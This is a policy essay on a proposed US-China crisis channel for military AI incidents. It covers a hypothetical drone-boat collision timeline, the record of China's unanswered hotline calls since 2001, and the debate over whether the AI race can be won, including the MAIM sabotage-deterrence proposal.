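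The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026) offers a sensible standard for judging all these proposals. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, she proposes judging September's dialogue and incident channel by whether they lower the risk of accidental escalation. She treats them as confidence-building measures because they neither restrain either country's AI nor include any means of enforcement or verification.

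A crisis line is modest enough that people on both sides of the argument over restraint can accept it, which is unusual in this field. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes enforceable limits on American AI and warns that two past arms treaties, on battleships and on biological weapons, also began as talks. It still supports setting up crisis channels, because they would not constrain American development.

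### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The idea of a line for autonomous systems predates the current diplomacy. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces. The parties would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult through their militaries when questions arose, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress.

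Horowitz and Scharre also worried that an autonomous boat could do something its commander would never have wanted, without malfunctioning. A human captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" and will bend a standing order that has stopped making sense, whereas an autonomous boat follows its program. An officer calling the other side about such an incident could not honestly describe it as either a malfunction or a deliberate act, so a hotline would need agreed wording for it.

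Existing rules can fail to cover encounters with uncrewed craft. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have broken the incidents-at-sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

The 2021 proposal's most useful feature is that its rules concern outward behaviour. A foreign navy can see whether a drone boat keeps its distance, even though it cannot inspect the boat's code. Horowitz and Scharre also looked for rules that each side would want to keep out of self-interest. For example, every country could announce that its autonomous vessels will fire only if fired upon, which would give an opponent who believes it good reason not to shoot first.

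Such rules can fail when a state gains by breaking them. Before the First World War, the law on capturing merchant ships did not anticipate submarines, which could not follow it without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. Governments tried to regulate submarines, but unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Horowitz and Scharre also acknowledge that American and Chinese forces have continued to have incidents despite the agreements of 1998 and 2014. They find some encouragement in a 2020 article by Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the PLA, who called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI.

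Supporters disagree about whether a military AI line should be separate from existing channels. Jiang wants a dedicated one. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a new standing dialogue, modelled on the maritime consultations, that would define incidents, share information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. But for military AI "in the physical world", they would adapt existing defence channels, including the Defense Telephone Link. Similarly, a War on the Rocks article and a longer CNAS report (2024) recommend amending US-China agreements to cover uncrewed craft.

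For ships and aircraft, adapting the existing arrangements looks like the better plan. Ten minutes after a collision, an officer may not know whether software played a part, and should not have to work out which phone to use. The argument for a separate line is stronger for cyber operations, because the existing encounter rules do not cover them and the officers who handle ships would be little help.

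### How the line would work

The process starts when someone notices a problem, such as an operator losing contact with a vehicle or an alarm showing that it has left its assigned area. The news then has to reach an office that can call the other country, and both governments are still building the reporting systems for this. The 2027 US defence authorisation bill proposes a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to *Turning AI Harms into Operational Risk* (2026), a paper by the software vendor RadarFirst. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Neither measure is evidence that a duty officer could alert the right office within minutes.

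Someone must then decide whether to call. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for civilian incidents, starting with whether AI was a cause. It excludes military uses, but it lists a few events, such as a developer losing control of a system, that should trigger a warning before anyone has confirmed harm. The United States and China could adopt similar automatic triggers for a military line. For example, they might agree to call whenever an armed autonomous vehicle is out of contact near the other's forces. Asking first whether AI was the cause would be a mistake, because the answer usually comes too late.

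The message itself should be short. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, argues that the channel should not try to solve the crisis or settle blame. Its job would be to "verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Qi, who teaches at Peking University, suggests a minimal template:

- the time window;
- the sector affected;
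- how confident the sender is about who or what was responsible;
- any signs of spoofing;
- the steps taken to contain the problem.

For an incident at sea, the template would also need a position and the number of craft involved. Honest callers would probably use Jiang's category "still under investigation" most often.

To acknowledge a message, the receiving side need only confirm that a named officer has it and say when the two sides will speak again. The receiving officer does not have to accept the sender's explanation, and would find it easier to reply if both sides understood that.

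Operators have to stop a failing AI system without waiting to learn why it failed. Finding the cause can take weeks, according to the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works for American intelligence agencies. The guidebook therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. For a group of drones running the same software, the plan might be to stop all of them. The operators should send that order before the call if they can, so that the caller can report it as well as express regret.

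A fuller explanation comes later, after engineers have read the logs. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the Track II dialogue, proposes in a reply to Sisson that militaries keep detailed records of AI errors, including cases where a system's decisions differ sharply from what its users expected. Sun also proposes building technical checks into the crisis channel to distinguish a real failure from a deliberate attack, but doesn't specify what the checks would be. It is also unclear whether the receiving side would believe a message without such checks.

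### An invented example: a drone boat north of Taiwan

In a hypothetical case, six unarmed, self-steering American patrol boats are watching shipping north of Taiwan at night. One misreads the radar return from a Chinese frigate, turns the wrong way and hits it, injuring two sailors. The frigate's captain reports that an American vessel has rammed the frigate. The Eastern Theater Command sends a destroyer, and 35 minutes after the collision the theater commander has to decide whether it may fire on the other five boats. The example assumes a direct line between the Eastern Theater Command and U.S. Pacific Command, which the unfinished military memorandum may or may not create.

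| Minutes after the collision | Step | What happens if it works | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Detection | The boat's impact alarm reaches its operators | The collision breaks the antenna, and the operators record a lost signal |
| 2–8 | Domestic reporting | The watch officer tells U.S. Pacific Command | The officer waits for proof of a collision |
| 8–17 | Decision to notify | A duty admiral uses standing authority to call | The admiral has no such authority and asks Washington |
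| 17–20 | Message | The caller gives the time and place, says the operators sent no order to approach the frigate, and says the cause is unknown | The caller blames a fault that nobody has confirmed |
| 20–22 | Acknowledgement | A Chinese duty officer repeats the message and passes it to the commander | Nobody answers, or the officer cannot reach the commander |
| 9–26 | Halt | The operators order the other five boats to stop at minute 9; the last confirms at minute 26 | One boat never confirms and keeps moving |
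| Days to weeks | Explanation | The Americans describe the radar error and what they have changed | The logs are secret, or they went down with the boat |

The Americans spend the first 17 minutes finding out what has happened and deciding whether to mention it. The call itself takes five minutes, so a faster phone would save almost no time. Giving the duty admiral standing authority to make the call would save much more. If the admiral has to wake officials in Washington and they take half an hour to agree, the message arrives after the Chinese commander has made the decision it was meant to inform.

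The boat that keeps moving is the worst failure in the table, because the Chinese can see it. If the caller says all five boats are stopping but the destroyer's radar shows one still moving, the commander has reason to doubt the rest of the message. The caller should instead say that the operators have *ordered* the boats to stop and that one has not yet confirmed, which is less reassuring but much safer. The two sides could agree on wording like this in advance and practise it.

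If the boat were Chinese, the steps would be the same, but their timing would depend on what a PLA duty officer is allowed to say without asking superiors. Sceptics of the hotline consider this its main weakness.

### What supporters concede

Supporters do not claim that a line would limit anyone's weapons. Even if everything in the example went well, the United States could correct the software and send the boats back the following week, and China could build more of its own. The CNAS report on uncrewed systems also concedes that successful confidence-building measures have been rare, although it considers measures built on existing safety rules at sea and in the air promising.

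The line also depends on each government learning quickly about its own incidents. Triolo points out that governments need companies to report before they can warn anyone, and the same applies to armed forces. A crew may be slow to report an embarrassing failure, or may not recognise that a failure has occurred. Horowitz and Scharre note that people operating automated and autonomous systems have sometimes misunderstood what their machines were doing, and that accidents followed. In the example, an alarm alerts the operators to the collision within two minutes. If they had first heard of it from an angry Chinese officer, they could have done little more than promise to look into it.

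## The case that a new line would go unanswered

In the drone-boat example, a Chinese duty officer answers the American call and repeats the message back within two minutes. Sceptics in both countries think this step is the most likely to fail. American sceptics point out that US officials have tried to reach Chinese leaders and generals in repeated crises. The equipment usually worked, but the officials often waited hours, days or months for an answer. Some Chinese sceptics doubt that China should want such a line. If either group is right, a dedicated line for military AI would also go unanswered.

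### The collision of 2001

The collision near Hainan happened shortly after nine on the morning of Sunday 1 April 2001, and the damaged US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane landed at a Chinese naval air base 26 minutes later. The two defence ministries did not yet have a telephone link, so the US ambassador in Beijing, a retired admiral named Joseph Prueher, had to try to reach the Chinese government. Prueher recalled in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026), an oral history of the crisis, that the Chinese foreign ministry was not accepting calls. Darryl Johnson, then a State Department official handling Asia, said in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) that the ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre, and that most senior leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. An assistant foreign minister received Prueher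 ten to twelve hours after the collision, at seven that evening by Johnson's account and about nine by Prueher's.

It is unclear whether George W. Bush also tried to phone the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin. Michael Green, who worked on Asia at the National Security Council, said 22 years later that Bush tried 12 times and never got through, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. But Cole's *China* (2001), written within weeks of the collision, reported that Bush credited the crew's release to a decision *not* to call, because Jiang could not be seen to give way to American pressure. In PBS's *Richard Armitage*, an interview from 13 April 2001, the deputy secretary of state confirmed only that some high-level attempts had failed, adding that in very difficult cases "it's sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone". The story of the 12 calls, though popular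 with sceptics, is weaker evidence than the embassy's fruitless efforts that Sunday.

The Americans could reach the foreign ministry, but this did not get them through to the PLA. The ministry said that US officials could see the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan kept them waiting until late on the third. Diplomats eventually settled the matter. Secretary of State Colin Powell's letter to Vice-Premier Qian Qichen on 4 April was apparently the turning point, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), and the two sides then traded drafts until Prueher signed the final letter on the 11th. In it, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance. Prueher had made a settlement easier by dropping the argument over who was at fault, which had taken up the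 first two days.

The Chinese government also kept its armed forces out of the follow-up. American officials hoped to meet about the collision under the maritime safety agreement the two countries had signed three years earlier. The Chinese side refused, ruled out a meeting between the two militaries and put the foreign ministry in charge.

### The silences of 2022 and 2023

By August 2022 the Defense Telephone Link had existed for 14 years. When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan that month, Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called their Chinese counterparts several times, but nobody called back, according to Republic World's *China's army officials 'ghosting' calls from Pentagon amid tensions over Taiwan* (2022), which cites Politico. The list of cancelled military talks that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued on 5 August, *The Ministry of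 Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), did not include the phone lines. The South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip* explained that direct lines between the ministers and between the chiefs of staff still existed, but the Chinese side was not answering them.

Some contact continued during this period. Austin met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia that November. In December lower-ranking officials discussed keeping channels open under the 2014 agreement on notifying each other of major activities, according to a Pentagon statement carried by Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet. But a year after Pelosi's visit the Pentagon was still complaining that China was "not enthusiastic" about channels, according to The Washington Times (2023). The two countries' most senior officers did not speak until 21 December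 2023, more than 16 months after the visit, when General Charles Brown held a video call with General Liu Zhenli. Biden and Xi had agreed to resume contact when they met the month before, although nothing about Taiwan had changed.

In the middle of this period, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Austin and Wei. Ratner (2023), the assistant secretary of defence responsible for the region, told a Senate committee that the Chinese side declined. The Washington Times (2023) reported that a Chinese spokesman, Tan Kefei, said the shooting had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation. So Chinese officials had received the request, considered it and refused it. The two countries' defence ministers did not meet again until May 2024, by which time Wei was out of office. The dispute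 over the balloon faded as relations improved, without any agreement to settle it.

The refusal probably did little harm, because the United States had already shot down the balloon and neither side was about to shoot at anything else. It could mean that Chinese officials will refuse even an easy call, or that they refused this one because so little depended on it.

### The calls that went through

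Milley's calls to General Li Zuocheng, the PLA's chief of joint staff, are the best evidence that the link can carry an important message. Milley's memo for Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, describes how they came about. From August 2020 Chinese scholars and officers voiced fears that the Trump administration would start a conflict to help it win the November election. On 21 October foreign media claimed that all five PLA theatre commands were on high alert. The next day the defence secretary, Mark Esper, told Milley to contact Li, and on 26 October Milley's staff worked through the US defence attaché in Beijing to arrange a call. The two generals spoke by secure video on 30 October.

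Milley later told senators that the message was to stay calm, and that "we are not going to attack you", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. Milley and his Chinese counterpart spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after a mob stormed the US Capitol. The PLA had asked for that conversation on 31 December, before the riot, and had offered a choice of two dates.

Reports at the end of January indicated that the PLA was lowering its readiness. Milley may deserve some of the credit, but Joe Biden's inauguration on the 20th would by itself have ended any fear of an attack ordered by Trump. Still, when the PLA was worried, it wanted to hear from an American general and used the link to do so.

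According to the same memo, Milley had no other way to reach the PLA, and arranging a call took "days if not weeks". After the October call, Milley asked for another on 18 November, but the timeline shows none until January. In between, the PLA protested against arms sales to Taiwan and refused to attend the maritime safety meeting. The October call came eight days after Esper's instruction, which was fast enough for a fear that had been building since August but would be too slow to help in a collision.

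### Why Chinese officials do not answer

Officials and scholars give four main reasons, and they disagree about how much weight each deserves.

A PLA officer cannot speak for China without a decision by Party leaders. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says that Chinese officers are generally reluctant even to start a discussion with Americans unless political leaders have authorised it. David Sedney, who negotiated the telephone link for the Pentagon, recalled in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked callers for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, he said, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, and then "nothing would happen".

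Leaders also need to know what happened before they can authorise anything. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific in 2001, learned at a later seminar in Beijing that five reports had gone up from Hainan after the collision. The navy, the army commander, the senior Party official and the governor had each sent one, and no two reports agreed. Chinese participants confirmed to Blair that their government had not known what to do. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to take bad news to the top.

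The problem of authority has even made it hard to agree on whom to call. In 2021 US defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked three times to talk to General Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, according to Haenle's *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (2021). Chinese media responded that protocol required him to ask for the defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Austin wanted to talk to someone who helped command the PLA, which the defence minister does not do. He first spoke to Wei in April 2022, more than a year after taking office (WSLS, *US Pentagon chief speaks for 1st time to Chinese counterpart*, 2022).

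Another explanation is that Chinese leaders see a hotline as protection for American operations near their coast. If the Pentagon knows it can resolve a collision by phone, it may send more surveillance flights and send them closer. Tan Kefei made a version of this argument publicly in 2021, when he said Washington should not claim to want a hotline while adding to its forces in the region. The worry is reasonable from the Chinese side, because Chinese officials want the patrols to stop, and an agreed way to handle accidents does make them less risky.

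Green goes further and thinks Chinese leaders want Americans to be "anxious and nervous". Haenle, a former White House China director, heard from some Chinese scholars that military contact is counterproductive because it reduces the uncertainty that helps deter the United States. Cha disagrees and thinks the silence comes from officials who are afraid of blame, rather than from leaders being unpredictable as a tactic.

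The last explanation is that China leaves calls unanswered to punish the United States. Ratner accused China of opening and shutting channels to show pleasure or displeasure, and Chinese officials have come close to agreeing. According to China Daily, China's defence ministry called the measures of August 2022, including the cancelled talks, a "necessary warning".

These explanations would leave different traces:

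| Explanation | What one would expect | Where it fits | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers must wait for leaders | Delay, then an answer | The first day in 2001 | The balloon, when a clear refusal came within days |
| A hotline protects US operations | Silence after incidents involving patrols and surveillance | The refusal of military talks in April 2001 | August 2022, when the quarrel was about a politician's visit |
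| Uncertainty deters the United States | Silence whenever tension is high | August 2022 | December 2020, when the PLA asked for a call |
| Silence is a penalty | A public complaint, then contact restored by a political decision | August 2022 to December 2023 | The first day in 2001, when officials were confused |

Leaders' refusal to answer as a penalty best explains the long silences, and duty officers' lack of authority to reply best explains the lost first hours. On a new line, leaders could save those hours by letting a duty officer acknowledge a message without asking anyone, but no procedure will make them answer if they have decided to send a message by staying silent.

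### The Jamestown Foundation and Tong Zhao

The most detailed study of the pattern, the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, concludes that China is deliberately selective in using its lines. It quotes Wang Xue of Nanjing University, who writes that China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure to prevent accidental escalation". The American theory is nearly the opposite, that an unanswered call makes escalation more likely. Wang presumably means that Americans will behave more carefully if they cannot get an explanation accepted.

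The study also found that a call to China requires notification, agreement to talk and scheduling before it takes place, with up to 48 hours allowed for a response. The only Chinese line that works without this delay connects front-line units on the Indian border. Chinese officials have therefore accepted immediate calls where soldiers face each other every day and local commanders have practical matters to discuss.

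The Jamestown Foundation infers from these cases that Chinese leaders answer when they are worried and stay silent when they see no immediate threat of escalation. The Milley calls and the balloon incident fit this well, but it would be dangerous for an American commander to rely on it. In 2001 the foreign ministry was silent because its leaders were away and its reports conflicted, not because it had calmly judged that nothing would escalate. A government preparing to attack might also stay silent.

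*China* (Mishra, 2024) reports a similar but more cautious view from Zhao, interviewed for the Institute for Security and Technology. Zhao thinks that China uses multilateral meetings for publicity and prefers "private, bilateral, direct communication" when it is truly concerned about escalation. Where no direct channel exists, it looks for a go-between, such as Pakistan and Romania in the early 1970s. If Zhao is right, China communicates more than the public record shows, because the Pentagon announces China's refusals while successful private messages may stay private.

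Neither view offers much comfort to supporters of an AI line, because both suggest that Chinese leaders will talk when they themselves are frightened. After an accident with an American drone, the Americans might be more anxious to talk than the Chinese.

### The American objection

Some American sceptics think a line could do harm even if Chinese officials agreed to it. James Fanell, a former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, told The Washington Times (2020) that China might make American commanders dependent on a channel "but then in the midst of a crisis fail to answer". If Chinese forces moved against a disputed reef and American procedures required the duty admiral to call before sending ships, the admiral's staff could spend the most important minutes of the crisis waiting for an answer. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings worried about the calls that do go through, since a reassuring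 caller may be lying or the voice may be faked.

Fanell's objection is a good argument against requiring commanders to wait for an answer before they act, but it is much weaker if they may act in the meantime. In the drone-boat example, the operators order the other boats to stop before anyone calls, so the order does not depend on a Chinese reply. Even without a formal rule, though, an officer with a hotline may hold back for five minutes because an answer seems likely, and an opponent who has studied American procedures would know that. Patricia Kim, then at the U.S. Institute of Peace, replied to such doubts in the same article that working crisis mechanisms are needed most when relations are poor. That is true, but the existing mechanisms have also worked worst during those periods.

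### Replies to the sceptics

Haenle's main reply is that the record is biased, because the news covers unanswered calls in famous crises but not incidents that two officers settle quietly. In March 2009 Chinese vessels harassed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. Haenle, who was working at the White House, says direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped resolve the incident. Kristen Gunness, who was advising the head of the US Navy, remembers that the phone "just rang" and that officials talked about 24 hours later. Both accounts are probably accurate. The contact was useful even though it came a day late, and the delay was tolerable because the ships were not shooting.

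The 48-hour window is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, since the 2008 agreement doesn't prevent top officials from talking immediately. Other lines already avoid the slow route through the capital. Zhao describes one for space that lets an American operations centre warn its Chinese counterpart directly of a possible satellite collision, bypassing the foreign ministry and the embassies. This is the most encouraging precedent for an AI line because a satellite warning is technical and involves no accusation, and the officer who receives it can act without making a statement on behalf of China.

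Some Chinese scholars want more contact too. Hu Bo of Peking University has called for a line between theatre commands, and Liu Mei, another Chinese researcher, has proposed one between the coastguards. Zhao thinks a theatre-level line might let headquarters talk without involving the central Party bureaucracy. This seems optimistic, because a general who needs permission to speak will still need it when the line runs to their own headquarters.

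The Jamestown Foundation suggests bringing in political commissars to address that difficulty. A commissar is the Party's representative in a PLA unit and shares authority with its commander. If the theatre command's commissar joined the call, the Party would be present when the commander spoke to a foreigner, and the leaders in Beijing might find it easier to let the conversation start. The change would be easy to try. But the commissar also has superiors and would probably be no freer than the commander to admit a fault or promise to hold fire, so the change would be more useful for acknowledging a message than for negotiating over it.

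Supporters can also point out that Chinese officials proposed the crisis memorandum in 2026 and are keen to have it, according to Kommersant. This is a change after two decades in which the Americans asked for lines and the Chinese hesitated. Kommersant also reported in November that Admiral Paparo might soon go to China, which would be the first visit by an American commander in the Pacific since 2015.

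But this contact has grown while relations were good. After meeting Dong Jun in Malaysia in 2025, Hegseth wrote that the relationship between the two countries "has never been better", as quoted in Liberal.gr's *Politico* (2025). Sceptics claim that Chinese officers would not answer in the week after a collision or a visit to Taiwan, and nothing in the past year has tested that claim.

### What would show that the pattern has changed

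The strongest evidence against this view would be Chinese officers answering a call within an hour or two of an incident for which their government publicly blames the United States. It would count for more if the incident involved a surveillance flight, because the caller would be asking for help that Chinese sceptics do not want to give. No such call has been well documented so far, and one would not prove much about a war over Taiwan.

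Contact that continues through a political dispute would be nearly as good. The next large American arms sale to Taiwan will probably bring a Chinese protest. If the working group and the maritime officers still meet on schedule, the penalty explanation will look weaker than it did in 2020 and 2022. It would also be progress if the PLA canceled a meeting but kept answering the phone, because that would mean Chinese leaders had begun to treat the line as separate from the dialogue.

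The text of the memorandum could provide earlier evidence. It would directly address the problem of authority if it replaced the 48-hour window with a duty to acknowledge messages at once, or named a duty officer in the Eastern Theater Command who could acknowledge them without asking Beijing. A general promise to communicate promptly or a signing ceremony would not address that problem.

The two sides could also test the line. Americans already know that Chinese staff will pick up for a scheduled check or a holiday greeting, so the test would have to be unannounced and require a substantive reply, such as confirming the position of a ship. Both sides could then record how long the reply took and whether it came from someone with access to the commander.

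## Two views of the AI race: that it must be won and that it cannot be

A crisis line would not settle how hard each country should push its AI development between crises. In September 2026, Donald Trump favored pushing as hard as possible. On September 13, a day after Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic urged developers to slow down, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. Later that month, at the UN General Assembly, he said the same of "SI", or super intelligence, and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Republic World's *'Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence'*. Days after agreeing to the AI incident channel, Trump added that the race would have a winner and a loser but no second place. Moskovsky Komsomolets, a Russian newspaper that reported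 the remark, noted that he gave no date or terms for the race.

Many scholars in both countries think that nobody can win the AI race, though they mean several different things by this. A smaller group expects the rivalry to continue but thinks each country will sabotage any attempt by the other to win.

### Why the race might have to be won

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued bluntly that the United States must win the AI race. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September, adding that if China pulled away on AI, nothing else would matter, including the American defence budget. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was partly trying to persuade Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Bessent also leads the American side of the AI talks with China and apparently sees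 no contradiction between the two positions. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), he made no commitment to slow development in his November speech about the talks.

Bessent's warning makes sense only if AI could give a country a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on a rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain how that might happen. Suppose a country runs 10,000 copies of an AI system that does AI research as well as the best humans and a hundred times as fast. Even if this makes progress only ten times faster, the country gets through a decade of AI development in a year. It could develop superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work, and use it to design weapons.

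Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A country with the lesser advantage could wreck a rival's power grid and other infrastructure with a cyberweapon, or overwhelm its forces with better drones, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with the greater advantage could locate the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down the missiles they fired, leaving the rival with no deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the greater advantage is possible, and thinks there are countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The lesser advantage is more plausible, and would be enough to worry a defence ministry.

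The case also depends on what China would do with a lead. Sean Durns, a foreign affairs analyst, argues in the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* that Beijing has lied about its weapons, COVID-19 and its spy balloons, and that it would be naive to trust it on a technology this important. CNAS's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* (2025) focuses less on war than on the risk that cheap Chinese technology will spread an authoritarian model of government as other countries rely less on American firms.

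Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry*, also written for CNAS, argues that the United States should try to win the race for the sake of safety. Drexel, who is now at the Hudson Institute, thinks the dangers of AI call for cooperation between the superpowers, but sees little chance of getting it from Beijing. If the two countries were nearly equal and China would not cooperate, each would lower its standards to keep up with the other. Drexel therefore wants the United States to seek "decisive technical superiority". He also considers China's poor safety culture the largest source of catastrophic risk, so he thinks replacing Chinese AI with American AI around the world might do more for safety than a limited agreement would.

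A lead could also give a country time for caution and defence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could use some months of its lead to make its systems safe while its rival was still catching up. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A country only just ahead would risk losing its lead if it delayed.

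Much of this case does not depend on superintelligence. H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, expects AI to transform military logistics and help commanders combine intelligence. Those changes could greatly help a country in a war over Taiwan. But Bessent's language becomes harder to justify as the expected gain shrinks.

### The Chinese counterpart

Chinese leaders talk more about taking high ground than about reaching a finishing line. China's current five-year plan aims to seize the "commanding heights" of technology, a military phrase for the positions from which an army controls a battlefield. Xi has repeatedly told the PLA to speed up what he calls "intelligentization", and wants it to be a world-class force by the middle of the century. Qi writes that both countries see AI as a commanding height in the struggle for strategic advantage, and that neither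 is willing to look weak in using it militarily, although China says it does not seek an arms race.

The Chinese phrase about high ground does not imply a contest with a single winner, because two armies can each hold a hill. An American planner would still find it alarming, because armies hold high ground to dominate whoever is below.

On the Chinese side, Victor Gao of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, takes a similar position to Bessent's. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Bessent as saying that America cannot pause because "China won't pause", and Gao as telling a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". Gao was not speaking for the government. But if Chinese officials agree with him, each country is racing mainly to stop the other from winning, and neither will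 be reassured when the other denies wanting to dominate.

Some scholars think American companies and officials have largely invented the race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to reach superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who quote this passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), agree that China is not obviously behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

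This claim is about superintelligence, and it can be true even if Qi is right that the two militaries are competing hard over drones, targeting and command systems. American officials often treat evidence of that military competition as evidence of a race to superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence of such a race, because a PLA officer can want better drones without believing in superintelligence.

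### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the prospect of decisive advantage as seriously as Aschenbrenner does, but conclude that rivals would prevent anyone from gaining it. Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

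According to this reasoning, a country whose bid for superintelligence succeeds can dominate its rivals, and one that loses control of what it builds endangers them anyway. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before either happens. They might begin by covertly degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a model, then openly attack the data centre's computers, and as a last resort bomb the building. A government that expects this will not make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers.

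They also reject the main alternatives. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine this as a compound in the American desert, visible to satellites, where many of the best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They think Beijing would respond before it succeeded. They are equally sceptical of a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a halt.

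Under MAIM, the two countries would still compete in chips, drones and economic growth, but they would share an interest in keeping the most dangerous systems away from terrorists. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, place data centres far from cities and allow some inspection of what goes on inside the centres.

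The underlying fear has precedents. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not go ahead, and China now has nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, although they think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

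In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out another weakness. If companies learn to protect their projects against hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles remains, and the standoff becomes dangerously unstable. Almost everybody recommends better security for other reasons, but it would remove the milder options first.

The two sides would also need to recognise a forbidden project. Satellites can detect a nuclear launch, but a laboratory moving from ordinary AI-assisted research to a runaway process might look much the same from outside for weeks, so an intelligence agency could strike too late or at the wrong building.

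MAIM would also complicate crisis communication, because under this scheme saboteurs try to cause malfunctions. An engineer whose system failed during a period of tension would have to wonder whether a foreign agency was responsible, and an officer who called the other side to report an accident might be calling the people who had caused it. The two governments would therefore need a reliable line for clear warnings about sabotage at least as much as for reports of accidents.

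### Four reasons for thinking nobody can win

Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, and Paul Triolo made the opposing case in a 2025 article, *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*. They traced American confidence to an early lead in advanced chips and to scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power. In a later essay for The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo added that the race already has losers, including chip companies facing disruption that he puts at hundreds of billions of dollars. A 2019 Carnegie Endowment commentary had already warned that the two countries would find it harder to share data and software for common purposes if Americans saw AI as an arms race.

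"Nobody can win" can mean that the race has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy any lead, that each side's gains make both less safe, or that the winner could lose control of what it built. These claims rest on different evidence and partly conflict, though people often treat them as one.

The claim about the finish line appears in an opinion article that The Cipher Brief, an American national security site, published before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. It describes AI as improving continuously, with no threshold beyond which a country has permanently won. On this view, an army's advantage depends on how fast it can put tested systems into use. The article says that the American military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model, so an army with a slightly worse model and quicker procurement could be better equipped. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will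 win permanently, but a temporary lead still matters, because a navy with better drones in 2028 could win a battle that year even if its rival caught up two years later.

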